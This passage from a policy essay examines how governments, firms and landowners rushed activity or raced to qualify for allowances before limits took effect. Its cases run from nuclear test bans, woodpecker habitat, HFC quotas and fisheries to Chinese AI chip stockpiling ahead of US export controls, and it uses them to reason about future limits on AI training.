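American testing peaked in 1962, with 96 tests plus two joint ones with Britain. Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests*, attribute the high number to the expected ban on explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which the two superpowers signed in August 1963. This case is harder to interpret than 1958 because the laboratories had almost three years of postponed work and the Soviet Union had just broken the moratorium with a huge series of tests. The last American test in the atmosphere was also on 4 November 1962, nine months before the signing, and laboratories racing a treaty would presumably have kept testing there until the ban.

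The size of American nuclear tests changed in the 1970s, although the number hardly did. President Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but only from 31 March 1976, which gave the laboratories almost 21 months' notice. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 24 American tests in 1973, 22 in 1974, 22 in 1975 and 20 in 1976, excluding joint tests with Britain.

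Within those steady totals, the laboratories fired about a dozen devices of more than 200 kilotons between May 1975 and 17 March 1976, compared with only a handful in the four and a half years before the signing. Four of the dozen came in the last month before the limit took effect, when the government also added two new yield ranges to its public reports.

Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, writes that the superpowers' need for very powerful tests had already fallen sharply by 1974, because missiles could now carry several separately aimed warheads. That makes the cluster of large tests look more like an effect of the deadline. Some of these warheads were probably due for full-power tests anyway, so the limit may have changed the timing of the tests more than their number. The laboratories seem to have run their largest tests first and left smaller ones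 until after March.

The limit had this effect before it was legally in force, because weapons designers believed both governments when they said they would respect the ceiling from March 1976. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explains that the White House delayed asking the Senate for ratification until negotiators had finished a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. Neither treaty entered into force until December 1990.

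The last deadline was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Governments knew roughly when to expect it, because the conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1995 had called for a complete test ban no later than 1996. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would end its three-year moratorium on testing, carry out eight tests by May 1996 and then sign the treaty. France wanted to confirm the design of a new warhead and collect data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. After worldwide protests it stopped at six tests, conducted between September 1995 and January 1996. The moratorium had postponed some of this work, but Chirac openly tied the series to the coming ban, which makes it a clear case of rushing before a limit.

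China is a much weaker case because it did not test any faster than in earlier years. It tested twice in 1992, once in 1993 and twice in 1994. In 1995 it tested on 15 May, only days after the conference ended, and again in August. It tested twice more in 1996 before announcing a moratorium. It may still have chosen its last experiments with the ban in mind.

In all these cases, an early test was sure to escape the limit. Physicists keep what they learned from tests done before a ban, so the chance of exemption in the model is effectively 100%, and backdating the ban would achieve nothing.

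### Cutting the forest before the woodpecker arrives

Nuclear testing involves a few governments, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved without a deadline. Finding a comparison group requires turning to economics. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) examined whether landowners in North Carolina cut down pine forest to avoid rules protecting the red-cockaded woodpecker.

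The woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. American law bars landowners from damaging the habitat of an endangered bird living on their land, but they can freely cut suitable forest until a woodpecker moves in. Guidelines issued in 1985 required owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. Owners can legally avoid this loss by cutting the trees before they are old enough to attract a bird. In 1996 the National Association of Home Builders described this to developers as the "scorched earth" technique.

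Lueck and Michael's model closely resembles the training-run example. In slightly simplified notation, the owner cuts early if

a × d × (T − U) > C.

Here a is the chance that a woodpecker arrives, d is the chance that the government detects it, T is the value of the timber, U is what the owner could still earn from protected forest (by selling pine straw, for instance), and C is the cost of cutting before the best age. The formula has no term for the chance of exemption because no woodpecker will come once the trees are gone.

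To test it, they used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned plots, first visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners had cut 385 of the plots between visits. The researchers could not ask each owner why, so they counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot to estimate how likely a bird was to arrive. They adjusted for the age and species of the trees, soil quality, the type of owner and, in some versions, timber value.

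Owners with more woodpeckers nearby were more likely to harvest their trees. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated chance of harvest during the period was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies, a typical number for the counties where the bird was most common. The average age at harvest was also 2.5 to 3.3 years lower in areas with many colonies than in areas with few, depending on the radius used to count colonies. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that everyone cut a little sooner. They calculate that the average would fall by three years if one owner in ten switched from a 70-year to a 40-year cycle.

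The 5-mile measure showed an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that some plots very close to colonies were already restricted, so their owners could not cut. More seriously, the woodpeckers were concentrated in one region, the Sandhills, so part of the difference might reflect something else about forestry there. In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang also found more cutting and more clear-cutting near known or suspected woodpecker habitat, but studied the same bird.

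Owners cut a small amount of forest, but the loss mattered for the species. Lueck and Michael estimate that owners in the southern coastal plain cut about 5,000 to 15,000 extra acres to avoid the rules, out of 961,000 acres old enough to be useful to the bird. In ideal conditions, the extra acres cut could have supported 25 to 76 colonies. The Sandhills, home to the state's largest population, had 371 colonies in 1990.

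Looser rules may have reduced the rush. In a later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) again found early cutting in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. In 1992 the government drafted guidelines that halved the acreage required per colony. In 1995 it began offering "safe harbor" agreements, under which an owner who protects an agreed number of woodpeckers faces no further restrictions if more arrive. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but timber markets and other conditions also changed in those years.

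Owners sometimes react much faster when a specific date or map is coming. In early 1999, North Carolina regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Lueck and Michael note that within a few months, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, also in North Carolina, cutting down mature pines after officials told them that mapmakers were looking for habitat to protect. These episodes have no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason for a sudden surge of that size.

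### The green paradox and the Acid Rain Program

In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policy could cause an early global rush. Owners of coal, oil and gas who expect governments to restrict fuel use later have a reason to extract and sell more now. The extra supply lowers the price, customers burn more, and emissions rise in the years before the policy takes effect. Sinn called this the "green paradox". Economists developed many theoretical versions of it before anyone tested it against data.

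Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, carried out what they believe was the first empirical test. They used the US Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-fired power stations. The program became law in November 1990, and its first phase began in January 1995, covering 263 generating units, mostly old and dirty. For four years, plant owners knew that a limit was coming but did not yet have to obey it. Burning more coal in those years would not have won them a larger allowance, because the law based allowances on fuel use in 1985–87.

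If Sinn was right, coal prices should have fallen in the meantime, and the affected power plants should have burned more coal. They should also have switched to coal with more sulphur, because its owners had the most to lose from the cap. The researchers examined monthly coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. They compared the amount of coal and its sulphur content at the affected plants with those at other plants in the same states that were not in the first phase.

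The price of coal bought for immediate delivery, rather than under long-term contract, did fall by about 9% between 1987–89 and 1990–92, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by roughly 40%. Something else may explain part of the fall in the overall price, because that comparison has no control group and most of 1990 came before the signing, although Bush had announced the plan in mid-1989.

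Di Maria and colleagues conclude that there is no substantive evidence of higher emissions before the limit. Overall, the affected plants burned no more coal than the comparison plants, but those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the open market increased their use by around 14 to 17% relative to other affected plants. Contrary to the prediction, the sulphur content of the coal that affected plants bought on the open market fell from 1991 onwards, by about 5 to 7% of its usual level relative to the comparison plants.

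Their explanation is that most plants had little room to respond. Plants bought most of their coal under contracts that averaged about ten years. Many already ran near full capacity, and four years was too short to justify expanding an old power station. Owners also had to prepare for the limit itself. In states where regulators had to approve each plant's compliance plan in advance, the affected plants cut the sulphur in their coal even further.

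The coal result narrows the argument without refuting it. The landowner with woodpeckers can act early just by cutting down trees, whereas a coal mine needs customers who are able to burn more coal. An AI developer is somewhere in between. If all its chips are busy, it can't add a training run without dropping another, and it may do what the weapons laboratories did in 1975 and start with the runs that the limit would forbid. If it has spare chips, perhaps stockpiled for the purpose, it could do more training in total. The compliance plans also suggest that if companies have to show early on how they will meet the limit, some may use the notice period to prepare.

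### When exempting past conduct makes sense

Because an exemption makes hurrying worthwhile, one might conclude that governments should never grant one. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, makes a general case in roughly that direction. Any change in the law brings gains and losses to people who made long-term investments before it. Kaplow argues that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like other business uncertainty. Nobody expects the government to compensate a firm that builds an umbrella factory for dry weather, and he thinks the risk of a new law deserves similar treatment.

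People should take the risk of a future limit into account when they invest. For example, a training run might cost 60 and earn 100 unless the model proves dangerous, in which case the government will ban it. If the chance of that is one half, the run will earn 50 on average, so a sensible developer doesn't start it. But a developer who expects an exemption counts on the full 100 and goes ahead, without the caution that the risk of a ban should have produced.

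This argument is strongest if governments impose limits for good reasons. If a limit is a mistake or a favour to a rival firm, investors cannot use the risk of that limit to judge the harm an investment might do. This concern applies to international agreements, because their terms depend on bargaining as well as on danger.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, identifies circumstances in which an exemption is efficient. People who complied with an old rule have already spent money on it, and adjusting to a new rule costs them more. Their earlier compliance also produced some of the benefit, so the new rule adds only the difference between the old rule's benefit and its own.

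For example, suppose a factory's smoke does 40 worth of damage. The old rule required a filter that costs 7 and prevents 32 of the damage, and a new filter costs 10 and prevents 38. A new factory should install the new filter, because its net benefit is 28 rather than 25. A factory that already has the old filter would pay 10 to prevent only 6 more damage, so it is better to leave that factory alone, even though its smoke is just as harmful.

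Kaplow and Shavell disagree less than it appears. Shavell's reasoning fits people who invested to meet an earlier standard, especially if they could not foresee the new one. Kaplow's concern is strongest for people who invested after they could foresee it. Setting the cutoff at the day a government first announces a limit roughly separates the two groups, which is why finance ministers often make tax changes effective from the day they announce them. But people usually begin to expect a limit before it is announced. Anyone who followed the calls for pacing in 2026 already had some reason to expect limits on training, so even a cutoff on announcement day would exempt some people who had rushed to invest before the limits.

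Shavell's argument also supports less protection for an existing AI model than for an existing factory filter. A stricter safety standard may add little if the model's developer already met an earlier one, but if there was no earlier standard, the new rule delivers its full benefit. The money spent on training is gone whatever the government decides, so the relevant loss is what users and the developer would give up if the model were withdrawn or modified. For a dangerous model, that loss could easily be smaller than the harm prevented.

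Refusing to exempt early movers works only if the rule can take away what they gained. A government can forbid a company to use a model finished after the cutoff, but it can't erase what the engineers learned from training it or recall copies once the model has been released for download. In these respects, a training run is like a nuclear test or a cleared forest. The remaining options are to make rushing more expensive, for instance by making developers liable for the safety work they skip, or to make waiting more attractive, as the safe harbor agreements did for landowners who kept their old pines.

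## Racing to qualify for a better status or a larger allowance

People racing to qualify want to be counted, because the count decides their later status or allowance. The landowners who cut their pines early, by contrast, wanted to make sure no official ever counted a woodpecker on their land.

Someone racing to qualify may have no present use for the activity and may even lose money on it, unlike a developer rushing to finish a model before a limit. The race to qualify also ends as soon as new activity stops counting toward the status or allowance, even if the limit is still a year away, whereas a rush to finish continues until the limit starts. This difference in timing helps to distinguish the two motives when the same people have both.

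### A past baseline and a future one

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, on 16 September 1987. It took effect on 1 January 1989, according to Du Toit's *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (2023). Industrial countries first had to freeze their production and use of CFCs, the most damaging gases, at the 1986 level, and later cut them. Because 1986 was already over when governments signed, a chemical company could not raise its country's allowance by making more CFCs in 1988, although it could still stockpile them before the freeze.

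The negotiators made an exception that let a country add a new plant's output to its 1986 figure if it had begun or contracted for the plant before the signing and had provided for it in national legislation before 1987. This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants. Because both dates had passed, nobody could start a plant to use the exception.

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1986, so the Montreal Protocol gave them a later baseline, set at their average use in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country could raise its allowance by using more in those years, but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person.

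In October 2016 the Kigali Amendment extended the protocol to HFCs, refrigerants that do not destroy ozone but warm the climate hundreds to thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide, weight for weight. EFCTC's *Kigali Amendment*, from a European industry body, sets out how the baselines combine past or future HFC use with a fixed addition for HCFCs, the older gases that HFCs were replacing:

| Countries | HFC years counted | Addition | First limit |
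|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 15% of HCFC baseline | 10% cut in 2019 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | 65% of HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2024 |
| Ten hot countries, including India | 2024–26 | 65% of HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2028 |

Developed countries could no longer change their count, but China had more than three years' notice before its baseline began, and India had more than seven.

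The case for later baseline years was that many developing countries were still switching from HCFCs to HFCs. A baseline of 2011–13 would have held them to their low HFC use in that period, when richer countries had already switched. During the talks, the Centre for Science and Environment's *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) dismissed developed countries' objections to the proposed years as quibbling. The Indian research group hoped that two sets of baseline years, one favoured by China and the other by India, would secure a deal. The negotiators chose later years, which reduced lock-in but left room for a race that a past baseline would have prevented.

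### Three years of selling at a loss

China makes about 70% of the world's HFCs and exports roughly half of its output, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. The Kigali Amendment sets only a national total, so the Chinese government had to decide how to divide it among companies. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's draft plan, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, gave each producer a yearly quota for each gas equal to its average verified output in 2020–22.

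The ministry drew up this plan in 2023, after the baseline period had ended, but producers had guessed the formula years earlier. HCFCs had been under quotas since 2013, and those quotas had raised prices by making supply scarce. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) describes some producers speeding up construction of new HFC plants to finish them before the baseline period. In 2019 the industry added annual capacity for 80,000 tonnes of R32, 60,000 tonnes of R125 and 30,000 tonnes of R134a, all of which are HFCs.

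A price war followed. In 2020 Juhua, the largest producer of R32, sold 45.67% more HFCs to outside customers than in the year before, at prices 31.91% lower, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. This implies that its revenue from those sales fell by about 1%. Its net profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. At the bottom of the market, producers were selling R32 for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne when it typically cost 18,000 to make.

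The losses make sense as a way to buy a larger quota. Suppose a producer makes one extra tonne of R32 in each of the three baseline years and loses 5,000 yuan on each. Its baseline average rises by one tonne, so for 15,000 yuan it gains the right to make one more tonne a year from 2024. China must cut its total by 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 and 80% in 2045. If the producer's quota shrinks in proportion, it can make an extra 5 + 5.4 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 16.4 tonnes by the end of 2044. Ignoring interest, it recovers its losses if it earns more than about 915 yuan on each of those tonnes. The appliance-industry site CHEAA reports that HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, so this was probably a good investment for many companies.

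The race for quota was a worse investment for the industry's factories. At the end of 2021 Chinese plants could make 499,000 tonnes of R32 a year, but they made 244,000 that year. They used about 43% of their R125 capacity and 39% of their R134a capacity. Idle capacity earned no quota, so companies that built plants for the race and then couldn't find buyers gained little. In December 2021 the government announced a ban on new capacity for five widely used HFCs from 1 January 2022, though Inside Climate News notes that plants with environmental approval might still go ahead. The ban shut out most newcomers with one baseline year left.

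### How much of this the baseline caused

The companies themselves blame the baseline. A representative of Sanmei, another large producer, told Securities Times that sales in 2023 would no longer affect the quota, so there was no reason to keep losing money. Yonghe had already stopped making R32 because it expected its sales from the previous few years to earn it roughly enough quota. The ministry agreed in *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, its note explaining the draft plan, that producers had kept the market well supplied during the baseline years to increase their quotas.

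The timing of HFC production supports the view that producers were racing for larger allowances. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary, shows that developing countries' production and use of HFCs peaked in 2022 and fell in 2023. The briefing presents the early fall as a significant achievement, but 2022 was also the last year used to set the limits for most of these countries, including China, which dominates the total. If producers had only been rushing to sell before a limit, they would have kept production high through 2023, since the freeze did not begin until January 2024.

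Other causes contributed to the low prices. *第三代制冷剂配额锁定基期结束，行业拐点临近* (Wang and Wang, 2023), a stockbroker's report, also blames the contest for quotas, but dates the start of the steep fall to 2019. The US Department of Commerce's *Difluoromethane (R–32) From the People's Republic of China* (2021) found that Chinese companies were already selling R32 in the United States below fair value in the second half of 2019. The baseline could still be partly to blame, because companies were by then building plants for it. But the pandemic also reduced demand, and several importers told the US International Trade Commission that the threat of US tariffs had lowered Chinese prices for R125.

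None of these accounts compares the Chinese producers with similar ones outside the baseline, as the woodpecker study compared landowners. Given what the companies said and when they stopped selling at a loss, the baseline very likely caused much of that selling, but nobody knows how many of the extra tonnes it caused.

Critics of Kigali often complain that its caps are too generous, which is a separate matter from racing. CEEW, an Indian think tank, writes of "inflated baselines", and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* reports that China's use in 2023 was only 85% of its cap. Much of the slack comes from the HCFC addition. Negotiators expected countries to be using 65% of their old HCFC level in 2020, but the Green Cooling Initiative's *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement* (2021) explains that many had cut much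 further with international funding and still received the full addition. The addition loosened the cap but gave no one a reason to race, because it depends on HCFC use in 2009–10 and making more HFCs in 2021 could not increase it.

China's ministry limited the damage slightly by not allocating the whole addition to companies in 2024, partly to avoid worsening the glut, but it did not discount the extra output from the baseline years. The final plan allowed HFC production equivalent to 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released*.

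Refrigerant makers had responded to a similar incentive before. Under an earlier climate scheme, they earned tradable credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22. Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* reports that producers, most of them Chinese, made more HCFC-22 than they needed, and made it inefficiently, so they would have more HFC-23 to destroy.

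American companies had no comparable race after Congress passed its own HFC law in December 2020, because the years that counted were already over. USITC reports that each company's allowance depended on the average of its three highest years of production or imports between 2011 and 2019. The last baseline year for India, Pakistan, Iran and the Gulf states ends on 31 December 2026, and their figures will show whether anyone repeated the Chinese race.

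### Fishing for a catch record

Fisheries regulators have faced this problem for decades. When a fishery has more boats than its fish stocks can support, a regulator can set a total catch for the year and give each boat a fixed share of it. Regulators usually base the shares on catch history, which is the amount each boat landed in certain past years, because this seems fair and because owners who already depend on the fishery will then accept the change.

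If fishermen expect quotas to be based on past catches, every fish they land may increase their later share. Suppose ten boats each catch 100 tonnes a year. If one catches 150 tonnes in the year used to set shares, its share rises from 10% to 150 ÷ 1,050, or 14.3%. If all ten do the same, each still gets 10%, but they have taken 500 extra tonnes from a stock the regulator was trying to protect. The regulator may then have to set a lower total catch.

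The Chinese producers had different incentives because Kigali sets no fixed total for companies to divide. A country's cap rises with its output in the baseline years, so all the producers could gain when they all made more, though the extra output harmed the atmosphere. Parties therefore have even less reason to restrain one another when the baseline also determines the total.

Iceland's early quotas show how easily a regulator can create this incentive by accident. In 1984 Iceland gave fishing boats shares of the cod catch based on their catches over the previous three years. From 1985 a boat could choose a limit on its days at sea instead. Boats that fished hard under that option could build up a larger catch record and claim a larger quota later. A 1990 law abolished the option.

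Some parties may find it easier to falsify a record of high activity than to build one. Scientists advising the international commission for Atlantic tuna suspected that countries had over-reported their bluefin catches in the mid-1990s, before quotas began in 1998, and under-reported them afterwards.

American regulators try to stop speculative fishing with control dates. When a regional fishery council starts considering limits on access, the government publishes a notice naming a date, often the day of the notice. It warns that anyone who enters the fishery after that date may get no credit for it if the council later restricts access. The notice usually adds that the council is not committed to using the date or to restricting access.

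A control date resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's backdated cutoff, except that it is only a warning. Fishermen may still take the risk of fishing after the date if the quota they might gain is valuable enough.

Whether fishermen believe the warning depends on what regulators have done before. The law makes it hard for regulators to be strict, because it requires them to consider present participation in a fishery as well as past dependence on it. Alaska's halibut quotas were based on each owner's best five years between 1984 and 1990, and only people who had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut or sablefish in 1988–90 qualified. The government published the final rule in 1993, and the quotas took effect in 1995. Fishermen disadvantaged by the rule sued. A federal appeals court upheld it, although the judges thought that relying on years so far back was close to the limit of what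 was reasonable.

A longer delay caused more trouble on the Pacific coast. Regulators there announced a control date of 6 November 2003 for boats that trawl for whiting and other groundfish, but individual quotas did not begin until 2011. The regulators gave boats no credit for whiting caught after 2003. Companies that had invested later sued, and a judge ordered the government to reconsider why it had ignored the recent years. The government reconsidered and kept the original dates, which an appeals court accepted in 2016. Keeping the old date made future control dates more believable, but it also gave quota to some people who had since fished less, at the expense of others who had fished more.

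### Did the test-ban treaty press India to test?

States also race to qualify, usually for a better status rather than a larger allowance. India's nuclear tests of May 1998 are the most frequently cited example, because they came less than two years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature.

India did not qualify for nuclear-weapon status because it first tested after the cutoff, and it was somewhat alarmed by the approaching test ban. In August 1996 it blocked the treaty text in Geneva, and its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would not sign then or later. The treaty could enter into force only if 44 named countries, including India, ratified it. If it was not in force three years after opening for signature, the countries that had ratified it could meet to discuss how to speed up its entry into force. Indian officials expected pressure to build ahead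 of that meeting in the autumn of 1999.

The best evidence that the timetable mattered comes from 1995 rather than 1998. While France was carrying out its last tests before the ban, India prepared its test site in the Rajasthan desert. American satellites detected the preparations, the United States protested, and in December Prime Minister Narasimha Rao decided not to test. India had not tested for 21 years, so its attempt to do so just before the ban was very probably a response to the ban.

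India let the treaty's opening pass without testing, then tested in 1998 after a change of government. The Bharatiya Janata Party, whose predecessor had called for an Indian bomb since the 1960s, took office that March after promising to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had ordered tests during his 13-day government in 1996 but called them off because he lacked a majority. In early April Pakistan tested a missile that could reach Indian cities, and on 11 and 13 May India announced five nuclear explosions.

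In a letter to President Clinton, Vajpayee justified India's 1998 nuclear tests by citing an openly nuclear China on India's border and China's help to Pakistan. Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, put more weight on the treaties, arguing that the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the pressure for a test ban were closing off an option India had preserved for decades. George Perkovich, in his 1999 history of the Indian bomb, attributes the tests more to domestic politics and to weapons scientists who had wanted for years to prove their designs.

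These accounts are largely compatible. The scientists wanted data, the treaty made waiting look risky, and the new government was willing to accept sanctions. The timetable probably strengthened the case for testing in 1998, but the governing party had wanted the bomb for three decades and might well have tested anyway.

It is also doubtful that India was racing to qualify. The test ban treats countries that have tested the same as those that haven't, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's list of nuclear-weapon states was closed. Vajpayee told parliament that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and added, "It is not a conferment that we seek." This may have been partly pride, since no conferment was available. But testing could give India only knowledge and a proven weapon before the chance to test ended, so 1998 was mostly an early rush. After the tests, India announced a moratorium and said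 it was open to discussing a formal commitment.

### The 2019 anti-satellite test

On 27 March 2019 an Indian missile destroyed one of India's own satellites about 300 kilometres above the Earth. Only the United States, Russia and China had previously shown they could do this. No treaty banned such tests, and none does now, but governments had argued for decades about limits on weapons in space. That week, a group of government experts that included an Indian member was meeting in Geneva to discuss possible elements of a treaty. The talks ended without agreement.

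In its published answers to questions about the test, India's foreign ministry came close to saying that qualifying for a better status was a motive. It said that India, as a major spacefaring nation with proven technology, expected to help draft future international law against an arms race in space. It also denied that India intended to join such a race and described the test as a way to protect the country's satellites.

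Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, an Indian space-policy analyst, had long warned that a future agreement could divide countries into those that had tested anti-satellite weapons and those that had not, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. On this reading, India tested so that any such agreement would count it among the countries that had. In 2012, V. K. Saraswat, then head of India's defence research agency, said the country had all the components of an anti-satellite weapon but would not destroy a real satellite because of the debris. His remark gives the argument some support, because if engineers could gain most of the military knowledge without a collision, part of the value of a collision lay in showing it to other governments.

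The threat from China is a simpler explanation for India's test. China destroyed a satellite in 2007 and went on to develop other ways of attacking spacecraft. Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the Indian test mainly as a response to that threat. Hitting a satellite in a visible test deters an opponent better than merely claiming to be able to do so. The timing also suited the government, because Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the success on television two weeks before voting began in a general election, and opposition parties complained.

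Fear of exclusion was probably one reason the government wanted a public test at some point, since it linked the test to future rule-making. But that fear does not explain the timing well, because no draft under discussion reserved rights for countries that had tested, and no deadline was near. Agency officials said that approval had come about two years earlier, and the target satellite went into orbit only in January 2019. The case shows that a government can conduct a test to qualify for a status that nobody has offered, if an earlier treaty has led it to expect one.

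India has not yet benefited from its test. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out any more destructive tests of this type, and the UN General Assembly called on all countries to do the same. India abstained. Such a promise binds every country equally, so countries that have already tested get no special privilege.

### Thirty million dollars for a piece of the seabed

In the 1970s, companies and governments began exploring the deep ocean floor for nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was about to place this seabed under an international authority, and the explorers feared for their investments. In April 1982, negotiators therefore adopted a resolution alongside the convention that created the status of pioneer investor and set an explicit price for qualifying.

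The resolution set conditions beyond total spending. It named France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four international consortia of mining companies. Each had to have spent at least $30 million, in 1982 dollars, on seabed exploration and related work before 1 January 1983, with at least a tenth of that spent on surveying and evaluating the area it wanted. Developing countries not on the list had until 1 January 1985. A state connected with the investor also had to sign the convention.

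In return, a pioneer could register an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greece, and explore it without competitors. It had to give up half of the area in stages and identify a second area of equal estimated value for the authority to reserve. When mining permits became available, pioneers would have priority over all other applicants except the authority's own mining company.

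For the consortia, this looks like ordinary grandfathering, because they had been spending since the 1970s and the deadline was only eight months away. Developing countries had more reason to race, because they had over two and a half years to reach the threshold. The preparatory commission later relaxed their deadline, and China registered in 1991 and South Korea in 1994. The change made the status easier to obtain and reduced the lock-in, but latecomers could also infer from it that a qualifying date might move.

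India's case shows how hard it is to infer motive. India collected its first nodules in 1981, while the terms were still under negotiation, and became the first registered pioneer in 1987. It had no immediate prospect of mining them, and no company mined nodules commercially in the four decades after the resolution. But a country that wants a secure supply of cobalt might explore the seabed anyway. The threshold was $30 million, and a government could reasonably spend that much to keep open the option of mining, without knowing whether it would ever mine.

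A related rule still rewards spending. The authority's 36-member council reserves four seats for countries chosen from the eight that have invested most in seabed mining. A newcomer can displace one of the eight by spending more, so the rule doesn't fix the ranking, but it does give countries a reason to keep outspending each other indefinitely.

### When a race to qualify is likely

The Chinese producers had strong reasons to race because the years that counted were still to come, the quota would last for more than two decades, and they could earn it by selling an ordinary product below cost. A baseline that covers future years matters most, because extra activity cannot change the count without one. Halibut quotas were valuable and lasted for many years, but Alaska's fishermen saw the final rule too late to land more fish in 1989.

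A permanent reward strengthens the incentive. If the extra Chinese quota had lasted only for the five years of the initial freeze, the producer in the worked example would have needed a profit of 3,000 yuan a tonne instead of 915 to recover its losses. Many producers would still have taken the risk when prices recovered, though fewer would have been willing to lose money for three years first.

How difficult it is to qualify depends on what the agreement counts as proof. One explosion or one shattered satellite can establish a claim in a day, at least for a country that already has the technology, and a false catch report takes almost no effort. A three-year average is harder to meet because the party has to keep up the activity throughout and satisfy the inspectors each time. However, this also means three years of the activity that the agreement is supposed to limit.

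## How AI firms and states have acted ahead of limits

No AI agreement has yet set a baseline or a qualifying date, so nobody has had the chance to race for grandfathered status. But AI companies have faced a series of national limits since 2022, and orders, prices and customs records show some of what they did beforehand. Most of these limits are export controls by the United States and its allies, meant to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China.

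Companies almost everywhere have wanted more AI chips since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so heavy buying before a limit doesn't by itself show that the limit caused it. The evidence is stronger if buying jumped on news of the limit, or if sales of similar goods outside the limit grew more slowly. Buyers' own explanations are also evidence, although most come from unnamed people.

### Orders for chips and memory

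In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the fastest AI chips, including the A100 from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 modified to fall just outside the rule. By the summer of 2023 those customers expected the United States to restrict the A800 too.

That August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, according to Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023), and the rest was for 2024. An extract in OODA Loop attributes the buying both to fear of new restrictions and to a general shortage of chips, and the size of the orders doesn't show how much each mattered. Prices give a little evidence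 on this. Li (2023) quotes a Chinese dealer as saying that news of an export ban had made everyone reluctant to sell, and that prices had risen by 20 to 30% in about a week. A shortage that had been building for months doesn't easily explain such a sudden rise, but this is one dealer's account.

The best evidence comes from that autumn. On 17 October 2023 the United States announced that it would restrict the A800 and several other chips from mid-November. Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips for 2024, and Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Nvidia was pushing to deliver some of them before the deadline. There is little doubt that the deadline caused this push, because it is hard to see why else a supplier would move 2024 deliveries into the last few weeks before the restrictions. On 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the government had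 already applied the rules to it, which cut the 30-day window to about a week.

Chinese companies next stocked up on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps AI processors supplied with data. Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more of it from Samsung since early 2024 because they expected American curbs, three people told Reuters (The Jakarta Post, 2024). One of them said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. This is moderate evidence, because the buyers' motive is clear but we can't tell how much of the 30% was extra without the share for earlier years. The United States was expected to announce the curbs that August but did so in December, giving the buyers four more months.

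The largest reported rush came in early 2025 and was for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May, according to Nikkei Asia reporting carried by KrASIA. The rush orders exceeded $12 billion. In April, after Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth, the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20. TechNode (2025) says the three companies "reportedly secured" a million chips, but Nikkei's source said deliveries fell short of that.

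Demand for AI in China was also rising quickly that spring, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the companies would have ordered many H20s anyway. But growing demand doesn't usually lead a company to ask for a year's supply by May. The episode is fairly strong evidence that an expected limit changed the timing of purchases, and weaker evidence that it changed the total.

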